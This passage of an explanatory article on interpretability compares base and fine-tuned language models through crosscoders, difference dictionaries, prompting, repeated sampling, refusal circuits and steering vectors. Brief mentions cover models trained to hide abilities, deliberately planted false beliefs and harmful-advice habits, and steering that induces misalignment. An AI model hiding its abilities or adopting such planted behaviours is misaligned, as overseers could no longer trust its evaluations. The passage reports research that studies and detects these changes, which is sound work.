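Repeating the calculation with the chat model's activations gives a second multiplier. The denominators are identical, so they cancel in the ratio of the two:

ν = β(base) / β(chat) = Σ*fᵢ*(*d*·*yᵢ*(base)) / Σ*fᵢ*(*d*·*yᵢ*(chat))

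The ratio ν compares how much signal the two models have along the chat direction on tokens where the latent is active. A value near 0 means the base model has almost none of this signal, and a value near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model. Values in between are ambiguous. A ratio of 0.5 could mean the base model has the signal at half strength on all of these tokens or at full strength on half of them.

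To identify the artefact responsible, Minder and colleagues apply the same formula to two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses what the crosscoder's other latents leave unexplained, which is where a signal ends up after Complete Shrinkage. In the first example it is 4/10, or 0.4. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction, where the signal appears if another base latent represents it instead. In the second example it is 0.5, because the base reconstruction contains the signal on the homework page but not in the user's message. A latent counts as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both examples fail.

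The cutoffs are above zero because models store more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts' directions therefore overlap, and unrelated signals can add a little to the ratio even for a concept specific to the chat model. But with these cutoffs, a faint version of a concept in the base model can go undetected. If the base signal in the first example had been 1 instead of 4, the error ratio would have been 0.1, and the latent would have passed.

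The ratio also measures only the chat direction. If fine-tuning rotated the error direction by 80 degrees, an equally strong signal in the base model would give a ratio of about 0.17. A crosscoder can in principle represent a rotated concept as a shared latent with two different directions, so the relative norm might reveal a shared concept that Latent Scaling misses, and using both measures is safer.

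### Most of the apparent novelties in Gemma were artefacts

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web pages and conversations. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Of these, 2,132 had ratios above 0.6, so the base model had much of the signal too. Only 201 had ratios below 0.4, and only 13 were below 0.2.

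A second crosscoder replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of text, up to an average of 100 per token. BatchTopK doesn't penalize longer directions, so nothing shrinks a weak base direction to zero. Decoupling also becomes wasteful, because it uses two active latents on the homework page where one would do. Only one of this crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6.

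They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the last two rows below, the starting model had already been through some fine-tuning, so it is not strictly a base model.

| Models compared | Apparently new, L1 | Of these, ratio above 0.6 | Apparently new, BatchTopK | Of these, ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
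| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder overstates novelty, but the BatchTopK crosscoder may well understate it because it favours shared latents. The zeros therefore don't show that medical training and extra reinforcement learning created no new concepts. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, beats a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the chat model alone, even though the second matters more to the chat model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model to remove this bias, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents that passed the checks.

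Even among the 134 latents, the base direction never vanishes. The latent with the highest relative norm, 0.953, has a base direction about 9% as long as its chat direction. It responds to false information in a user's message, so it closely resembles the arithmetic checker. A similar latent had a strength of 48 when a user placed the Eiffel Tower in Texas and zero when the user placed it in Paris.

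### Do the surviving latents matter?

A latent could be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on its predictions. To check, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat directions of selected latents at their measured strengths, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. Adding useful latents should reduce this divergence.

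Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens tested, where base and chat models differ most. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm was a good guide to which latents mattered. Of the 3,176 latents with the highest values, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents ranked as most chat-specific by relative norm did no better than the others. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling worked almost as well as the BatchTopK ranking. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found real differences, but the relative norm could not separate them from the artefacts.

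This experiment is good evidence that the surviving latents carry information that the chat model uses and the base activations lack or contain only weakly. It also shows that the dictionary misses a lot. Over whole responses, adding what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than adding what it reconstructed. A mechanism created by fine-tuning could easily be in the part that was not reconstructed, so no latent would represent it.

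About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Giving the hybrid the chat model's activations on those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Some of what looks new may therefore be information the base model already had, which the chat model gathers at different tokens. A crosscoder that another team trained without the chat template had 265 chat-only latents among 16,384, or 1.6%, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder above. Its dictionary was also much smaller, so the missing template may explain only part of the difference.

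### Dictionaries of the difference

A dictionary meant to find what changed doesn't need to describe what stayed the same. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, subtracted the base activation from the chat activation on each token and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the result. In the same kind of hybrid test, this difference SAE removed 88% of the divergence, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still removed 82%, so the method's success was not due to a larger dictionary.

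Subtraction makes novelty harder to judge, though. If the error signal has size 10 in the chat model and 4 in the base model, the difference is 6, the same as for an entirely new signal of size 6. A concept also leaves a difference if it is rotated or appears in new contexts. Dumas and colleagues therefore apply Latent Scaling to the difference latents as well, which in this example would again give a ratio of 0.4.

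Narrow fine-tuning is a harder case, because a small change in the activations contributes little to the total error and an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the latents for differences between the models and trains those latents alone to predict the fine-tuned model's activation minus the earlier model's. It also has each model answer 100,000 prompts and runs both models on all the answers, which gives the crosscoder more text on which the two differ.

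The method found at least one latent related to the trained change in all ten models tested. Each model had a known change, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. An earlier crosscoder that also designates some latents as shared succeeded on six of the models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active latents succeeded on four.

Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every latent reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, on a scale where 0.5 means its directions in the two models are equally long. The method apparently does not produce false differences when there are none to find. The test does not show whether it works when both models have a concept at different strengths, the case in which the L1 crosscoder failed.

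Delta-Crosscoder's success on all ten models shows that it is good at finding what fine-tuning changed, but not that fine-tuning created what it found. Several of the starting models were instruction-tuned rather than base models. When Kassem and colleagues added the baking latent to the model from before the narrow fine-tuning, it endorsed a false claim about oven temperature that it otherwise rejected. For the latents behind harmful advice, they interpret the same kind of result as a sign that the earlier model already had the capability but normally did not use it. Finding a concept among the latents reserved for differences therefore does not prove that the earlier model lacked it.

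### How far a surviving latent goes

Even if the false-information latent in Gemma passes every check, the base model might already represent falsehood. Latent Scaling weights each token by the latent's strength, so texts on which the latent is inactive don't affect the ratio. The ratio could therefore be close to zero even if the base model represents falsehood along the same direction, but only on fact-checking websites where the chat latent is inactive. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that became active in different contexts.

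They have some evidence against the second explanation for the 134 latents. They searched the BatchTopK crosscoder for shared or base-leaning latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a chat-only latent, and found none. This makes it less likely that a concept simply moved from one context to another. However, the dictionary may have no latent for a concept that the base model uses rarely, as the London boroughs example showed, and a concept whose direction has rotated a good deal would also fail to match.

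The base model might also have the signal at layer 10 or 16, or in a form that no single direction captures. A researcher could reduce these doubts by training dictionaries on other layers and by including texts where detecting falsehoods would help a base model predict the next token. Until then, the latent is evidence only of something specific to the chat model at layer 13, on the web pages and conversations tested, and among concepts that a linear dictionary can express. That isn't enough to conclude that the base model lacks the concept.

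## Can prompts, examples or repeated sampling bring the behaviour out of the base model?

They often can. A base model that leaves a wrong sum uncorrected may correct it when the surrounding text makes a correction likely, or when a researcher samples a few hundred continuations instead of one. Prompting and sampling test the behaviour directly and need no access to the model's activations. Researchers have used them to find refusals in base models, which many people had assumed never refused, and correct solutions to many of the maths problems that models seem to learn to solve through reinforcement learning. A success can also mislead, because the prompt itself may have taught the model the behaviour, or the base model may have learned it from text written by another developer's chatbot.

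### Making the input look like a request

A request given to a base model on its own could be the start of many kinds of document. "How do I remove a wine stain?" might open a list of household questions, in which case a second question is a better continuation than an answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes continuing with another question as typical of base models. Scoring that continuation as a failure shows which kind of document the model predicted, but almost nothing about whether it can explain how to remove a wine stain.

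Chat-style formatting removes most of the ambiguity. The researcher labels the request as a user's and ends the prompt with a label for the assistant, so that an assistant's reply is the likely continuation. In a 2024 experiment on refusal, the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with the template of its chat version, but the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. The researchers therefore added colons to Gemma's labels and changed "model" to "assistant". If they had kept the official template, they might have concluded that this base model could not respond to requests at all. The label probably also affects the content of the reply, since a "henchman" in pretraining text would refuse less often than an "assistant".

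Few-shot prompting puts several completed examples before the real question. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare where base and fine-tuned models store facts, which required both to judge statements in the same format. Each prompt gave two true and two false statements, labelled and in random order, before the statement to be judged. Without these examples, the base model might have continued with another statement, leaving no judgement to trace. Activation patching then gave nearly the same map of important layers and tokens for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and for its fine-tuned versions, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of facts.

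### When the prompt supplies the behaviour

Examples in a prompt can teach a behaviour as well as reveal it, because language models pick up patterns from a prompt and continue them without any change to their weights (in-context learning). After three examples of an assistant refusing a request, almost any competent text predictor is likely to produce a fourth refusal, so that refusal is weak evidence about what the model learned in pretraining. A richer prompt raises both the test's sensitivity and its false positive rate.

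An instruction can also bring out the behaviour without examples. Vicuna 7B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 1 7B, normally receives an opening statement about a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The researchers in the 2024 experiment left this statement out when they tested the base model, because they did not want the prompt to contribute too much to the behaviour. A follow-up test on Pythia 12B, a base model whose pretraining text is public, suggests their concern was justified. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels for user and assistant, and 100% when Vicuna's statement came first.

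The statement mentions neither harm nor refusing, so Pythia was not simply following an instruction to refuse. But in many of its refusals, it said that it did not understand or could not help. Without the refusal rate for harmless requests, we can't tell whether the 100% refusal rate means that Pythia recognised the harmful requests or that it refused everything.

In the case of the arithmetic checker, a base model can learn from a page of marked homework in its prompt to write a correction after a wrong sum, but the page doesn't show which later sums are wrong. If the model corrects the wrong sums and leaves the right ones alone, on numbers that don't appear in the prompt, it must have detected the errors itself. The prompt may still have supplied the connection between the error signal and the correcting phrase.

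A researcher could check this by giving the teacher in the examples an arbitrary rule, such as marking every sum whose total is even, whether or not the answer is correct. If the base model learns this rule from three examples as easily as it learns real correction, then three examples are enough to create a connection of this kind. Its success with real corrections would then not show that pretraining had created one.

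### How many attempts does a rare behaviour need?

Repeated sampling gives an unlikely behaviour more chances to appear without changing the prompt. The probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is again the success rate per attempt. With *p* = 1% and 256 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
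|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

Each entry is the probability that a search detects a behaviour with that success rate. A search with 256 attempts will therefore usually detect a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred attempts, but will probably miss one that occurs once in a thousand. It is nearly useless for much rarer behaviours, including abilities that researchers have trained a model to hide.

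Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has only one possible output. A model that refuses a request in 40% of random samples may never refuse it under greedy decoding.

More attempts also mean more accidental successes. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would be right once in a thousand tries on average, and would have a 64% chance of getting the answer at least once in 1,024 tries, the number in the last column of the table.

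### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model's reach?

Repeated sampling is behind one of the main disputes about what fine-tuning adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. They scored models by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

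A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 1% of attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 1% to 54%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving any given one, while the trained model can solve at most six of the ten.

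Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and taught them no new kinds of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. They gave the base models no worked examples, so that in-context learning could not explain the successes. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which shows that pass@*k* can detect an expansion in what a model can solve.

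Yue and colleagues have weaker evidence that the base model might have written the trained models' solutions, because they compared probabilities on just two problems. Their coding and visual experiments also started from instruction-tuned models, so only the mathematical results concern base models in the strict sense.

Lucky guesses probably account for some of the base models' success in mathematics at large *k*, but they are a much less plausible explanation for the coding results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest mathematics problems that the base model solved at all. At least one solution was valid in 24 of 25 school-level problems and in five of six clear cases from AIME. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applied a stricter score to a different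 pair of models, counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. It found that the base version of Qwen2.5-32B often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, while the trained model's solutions met the stricter standard. An 8-billion-parameter model did the grading, and such a grader makes mistakes.

The choice of problems matters more. Pretraining text is full of school and competition mathematics, so a base model has usually seen every technique those problems require. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on a puzzle, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. The model learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and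 then "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. Reducing the harder strings one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every rewrite against the rules, and most of the shortcuts were valid.

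This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that sampling would practically never find, but weaker evidence that no part of the procedure existed before. The pretrained model solved three of 16 problems on the second level and one of 16 on the third, where the ordinary steps no longer fit within the token limit, so it must occasionally have skipped a step, validly or not. The limit also made the problems harder, and with more tokens the pretrained model might have solved some of them one step at a time.

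Training can take a model from almost never solving a problem to often solving it without teaching it any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by errors compounding across steps. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It gets all 30 right in about 0.002% of attempts, so 1,024 attempts have only a 2% chance of producing a correct solution. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 21% of single attempts. Measured by pass@*k*, the problem has gone from almost unsolvable to fairly easy, although the base model could already do each step.

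A base model may also fail a problem because it reaches the length limit before finishing its answer, which is not evidence that it lacks the ability to solve it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, which it calls bases although all of them were already reasoning models. When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from whether a model finished in time. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' score rose from 0.44 to 0.80 when they were given 64,000 tokens, compared with 0.68 for the trained models at 4,000 tokens.

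Yang then took the trained models' score on problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, and subtracted the starting model's score on problems that the trained models had finished and got wrong in all eight. The difference was never more than 2.1 percentage points. Eight attempts is a weak test, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight. But this weakness favours the trained models, which strengthens the finding. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as such after Yang resampled or read the solutions.

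Results on longer training are mixed. The best-known evidence that it helps comes from ProRL, a recipe that trains for many more steps on a wider range of tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises the ProRL results as a lasting expansion of what the model can solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, and plateaus on others. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained for four times as long improved only slightly and did not change its strategy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports cancelling a long training run because the model from a shorter run solved 19 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, against 20 for the base model, and solved none of the ten that the base model had failed. Cancelling was a sensible way to save money, but 64 failures on a problem are still compatible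 with a 4% chance of success per attempt, and the ProRL recipe had not been tried.

A model can also learn to solve new problems while its average pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while others could no longer be solved. The average fell because more problems were lost than gained.

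By late 2026, the evidence supported the narrower claim that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. It can also produce solutions that the base model would not find in a thousand attempts, especially when a task requires combining known steps in ways that pretraining never rewarded. How often this happens in large models with long training is still unknown.

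Neither result settles whether the mechanism is new, since a base model can reach the right answer through a different mechanism, or have the representations without the behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improved arithmetic reasoning by changing the distribution of outputs, and left the internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. If that holds generally, an error signal like the checker's would usually exist before the behaviour that reveals it.

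### Do base models refuse?

Among these cases, researchers have applied the most kinds of test to refusal. Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that base models do not refuse harmful requests. In each of 13 chat models, they had found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled whether the model refused. To test whether fine-tuning had created this direction, they compared four of the chat models with their base models on harmful and harmless instructions. The base models' activations aligned with the direction much more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, almost as in the chat models. Arditi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing representation.

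But Arditi and colleagues gave the base models only the instruction and a line break, with nothing to indicate that an assistant should reply. The experiment shows that a base model separates harmful instructions from harmless ones along this direction, but it doesn't test whether the model would refuse. They also acknowledge that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger", which a model would need to represent in any case to predict text well.

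The 2024 experiment with chat-style prompts put 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, which shows that the base models were not just declining at random. The 48% may be too low, since the researchers used greedy decoding and counted only replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase.

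They also added the chat model's refusal direction to the base model's activations, which raised its refusal rate on the harmful requests to over 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, the base model's own refusals also depended on that direction. So in these two models, the concept, the behaviour and at least part of the connection between them existed before chat fine-tuning made refusals more frequent.

Du and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that post-training changes the refusal direction. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests when prompted in a plain user-and-assistant format. They computed a separate refusal direction for the base model and each fine-tuned version, and the base model's direction was very different from the others. Adding the instruction-tuned model's own direction to it made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's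 direction made it refuse 8%. The figures were 75% and 9% for Gemma 2 9B, and 68% and 27% for Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

The two findings are compatible because the earlier experiment showed that a direction from the chat model works in the base model, while Du and colleagues showed that one from the base model works poorly in the chat model. They obtained their direction by subtracting the base model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Since the base model refuses only about a fifth of the harmful requests, the direction may have more to do with their subject than with refusing. A further complication is that this direction made their version of Llama with supervised fine-tuning alone refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that this version was unusually prone to refuse and that later preference training reduced the tendency.

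### A circuit that researchers selected for refusing

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for a refusal circuit in three models that they describe as pretrained only. Llama 3 8B refused 48.0% of a set of harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 35.2%, and Mistral 7B refused 15.6%. The Mistral figure may not come from a base model, because the appendix lists that model as the instruction-tuned version. The rates also depend heavily on the requests. Qwen refused 61% of a second set.

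The circuit consists of neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons. Yu and colleagues gave each neuron an on-off switch, together called a mask, and left the model's weights unchanged. An optimiser then adjusted the mask until the model refused when only the selected neurons were on and gave compliant answers when only the others were on. It selected between 0.74% and 0.80% of the neurons. The model refused every new harmful request with only the selected neurons on, and none with only the others on.

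Those two figures are less impressive than they look, because the optimiser was searching for them. The results on new requests show that the mask does more than memorise its training examples, but not that the base model itself relies on these neurons when it refuses. An optimised mask can find a behaviour even in an untrained network. All the requests in this test were harmful, so a network that refused everything would also score 100%. Every attention head stayed switched on, so the selected neurons are not a complete circuit that takes up under 1% of the model.

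A better test is to disable the selected neurons in the full model and compare the effect with that of disabling the same number at random. Disabling the selected neurons almost eliminated refusals in all three models. Disabling random neurons lowered refusals from 55% to 38% in Llama and from 61% to 23% in Qwen, but raised them from 36% to 42% in Mistral. The selected neurons clearly have a stronger effect than random ones, but in Qwen the random neurons still produced a drop more than half as large. Each model had only one random selection, so it is hard to say how typical these figures are.

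Yu and colleagues also repeated the search on a single version of Llama. Independent runs found circuits that produced refusals equally well but had an average overlap of only 0.26, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. If two circuits are the same size, this means they share about 41% of their neurons. Two random selections of this size would have an overlap of about 0.004, so the searches were finding something real, but many different selections of neurons can produce refusals and none of them is the only refusal circuit.

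As with feature dictionaries, separate searches of a base model and its chat version could therefore disagree this much even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. When Yu and colleagues followed the circuit through safety training, they started each search from the previous result. The circuits of neighbouring versions then overlapped by 0.78 to 0.98, and the base model's circuit overlapped with later ones by about 0.60. Some of this overlap comes from where the searches started, so the figures are a poor measure of how much the model changed.

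Training provides the most useful evidence that the neurons matter. Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the neurons they had selected in the base model, and compared this with training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Llama initially gave harmful answers to 50% of the requests in a standard test. Over four runs, the average fell to 5% with the selected neurons and to 20% with the random ones. Training the base model's circuit is evidently a good way to strengthen refusal. Training random neurons also worked fairly well, so the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning works through this circuit.

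### Refusals that base models learned from chatbots

A recent base model may refuse because it has read many refusals by chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its answers soon spread across the web and into the text that developers collect for pretraining. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both released later. Some developers also add such material deliberately. The report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes using earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text and mixing in instruction data. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, which may also have made refusals relatively more common.

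In such a model, "already in the base model" may mean that another model's post-training created the behaviour and the base model copied it. This matters a great deal to anyone asking whether predicting human writing is enough to produce refusal, though not to a developer asking what a particular round of fine-tuning added, since the behaviour was there beforehand. It also weakens the comparison of mechanisms. A base model and its chat version might share a refusal direction because both learned from the same style of chatbot answer.

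LLaMA 1 7B was trained on web text from before ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests, so training on chatbot text is not necessary for refusal. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralising. Steering with a refusal direction could make LLaMA refuse more, as in the newer models, but when the direction came from LLaMA's own activations, the model often claimed to be incapable or not to understand. LLaMA's ordinary refusals did not seem to depend on a single direction, while Vicuna's did, and only on the one computed from Vicuna itself. For this pair, the evidence therefore suggests that fine-tuning added a mechanism or considerably changed the existing one.

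Pythia 12B was also trained on data collected before ChatGPT, and its 13% is probably closer to what human writing alone produces in a model of modest ability. A plausible source is the many people online who reply that they are sorry but can't help because they don't know how, which would fit the refusals from incompetence in both Pythia and LLaMA. A model that has learned to say this has learned the wording of a refusal, but not the reason chat models are trained to act on.

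LLaMA 1's weaker ability, as well as its earlier date, could explain some of the contrast with Qwen and Gemma. Its answers were often poor in general, and sometimes it only repeated the request. To isolate the effect of chatbot text, a researcher would have to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with such text and one without, and give both the same fine-tuning.

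## What does it show when a steering vector works, or fails, in the base model?

When a steering vector works, it usually shows that the base model has part of the mechanism. Which part depends on the model the vector came from. A failure shows much less, because a badly chosen vector also fails in a model that has the whole mechanism. Unlike a prompt, a vector adds a signal directly to the activations. If the base model fails to correct "17 + 26 = 53" because its error signal is weak or absent, a researcher can add that signal and see whether the model then corrects the sum.

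### Computing the vector

Researchers usually compute the vector as a difference of means. If M⁺ is a set of text positions where the behaviour occurs or is about to occur, M⁻ a set where it does not, and *h*(*p*) the activation at position *p* in a chosen layer, the vector is:

*v* = (1/|M⁺|) Σ *h*(*p*) over all *p* in M⁺ − (1/|M⁻|) Σ *h*(*q*) over all *q* in M⁻

Steering then replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength. For the arithmetic checker, M⁺ would contain the positions just after wrong sums and M⁻ the positions just after right ones. What the two sets share cancels out, but accidental differences remain. If the wrong sums happen to contain larger numbers, the vector also encodes the size of the numbers.

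Some researchers subtract the average over all positions, including those in M⁺. If every position counts equally, this gives the same direction but multiplies the length by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of positions in M⁺. The difference is negligible for a rare behaviour such as backtracking.

### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

With a base model and a fine-tuned model, there are four combinations.

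| Taken from | Added to | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | The direction influences the behaviour in the fine-tuned model | The vector is probably a poor one, so its failure elsewhere means little |
| Base | Fine-tuned | The base model's activations contain a signal that the fine-tuned model can use | The base model may lack the signal, or have it along a different direction |
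| Fine-tuned | Base | The base model's later layers can turn the signal into the behaviour | The connection may be missing, or the base model may need a different direction or strength |
| Base | Base | The base model has both the signal and a connection from it to the behaviour | The connection may be missing, or the vector may be a poor one |

If a steering vector taken from the fine-tuned model also works in the base model, as refusal vectors did, that doesn't show that the base model ever produces the signal itself. Adding the error direction might make the base model write "that is wrong" after any sum, including correct ones. The base model may already respond to the signal, but the model may have learned to compute it only during fine-tuning.

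This limit matters more when the vector is the difference between two models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes running a model on the same prompts before and after narrow fine-tuning and averaging the change in its activations. That average is then added to the original model's activations. Such a vector carries the output of whatever fine-tuning built in the layers below. If the original model then misbehaves, this shows that its later layers can respond to the vector, though its earlier layers may be unable to compute it.

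### Backtracking in a distilled reasoning model

Steering vectors from either model can work in the fine-tuned model but fail in the base model. This pattern suggests that the base model has the signal but lacks the connection from it to the behavior. Ward and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation, which means training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

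Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model write solutions to 300 problems and used GPT-4o to label the sentences in which the reasoning model backtracked. They then ran both the base model and the reasoning model on these solutions and computed one vector from each model's activations at layer 10 of 32. They took the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from these positions worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself, which makes it more plausible that the direction helps cause the behaviour.

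The base model's vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector had this effect in the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and the base model's vector did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented a more abstract concept, and that fine-tuning taught the model to use that concept to trigger backtracking.

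The evidence for the existing representation is fairly good, but the cosine similarity adds little. Both models were given the same text, and if fine-tuning changes most activations only slightly, vectors for almost any property of that text would be similar. Similarity also doesn't reliably predict a vector's effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a vector for Gemma 3 12B that worked on other datasets even though it didn't align with those datasets' own vectors. Vectors for another model aligned moderately but had no effect.

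It is less clear what the direction represents. The direction is active almost everywhere in the reasoning model's text. Ward and colleagues found that either the direction or backtracking can appear without the other, so they suggest the direction is one of several signals that contribute to backtracking. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though the increase was much smaller than with the vector. Perhaps this model is so prone to backtracking that many kinds of disturbance can trigger it.

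The direction could represent doubt in general. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, asked three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to rate their confidence after each answer they proposed, then computed a vector from the high and low ratings. This vector changed the probability of a backtracking word about as much as a vector based on whether the model went on to reconsider or stop, though the two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Cheng and colleagues didn't test base models, but a base model very probably represents doubt. If the direction Ward and colleagues found represents doubt in general, the base model does have the part of the mechanism that fine-tuning reuses, but this is unsurprising.

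Their evidence for the missing connection is weaker, because it rests on a failure to steer the base model. Counting "wait" and "hmm" would miss a base model that backtracked by writing "no, that's wrong". The count was a rough measure even in the reasoning model. GPT-4o classed 63% of sentences containing the keyword as backtracking without steering and 48% at the two highest strengths, although the researchers put the figure at about 83% from their own reading. The layer that works best in the reasoning model may also not be the best one in the base model. All of this evidence comes from one pair of models, and the reasoning model was trained by imitation, not by reinforcement learning.

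### Steering a base model through a whole solution

A more ambitious test is to rebuild a reasoning model's performance from the base model and a few steering vectors. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced this approach, which they call constructive model diffing, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), and greatly revised it for ICML 2026. They use "thinking models" to mean reasoning models.

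The 2026 version first uses a very small sparse autoencoder, with one latent per category (15 for one of the models), to sort the sentences in a thinking model's solutions into categories such as breaking down the problem, calculating, or announcing the answer. The base model then processes these solutions. Wherever its most likely next token differs from the one in the solution, training adjusts the vector for that sentence's category to make the solution's token more likely. A small network learns how strongly to apply the vector at each position, and the base model's weights stay fixed.

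To test the vectors, Venhoff and colleagues have the base model write its own solution while the thinking model reads along. Where the two models disagree about the next token, the autoencoder uses the thinking model's activations to choose a category, and the base model receives that category's vector. The result is a hybrid. Its score is the share of the gap between the two models that it recovers:

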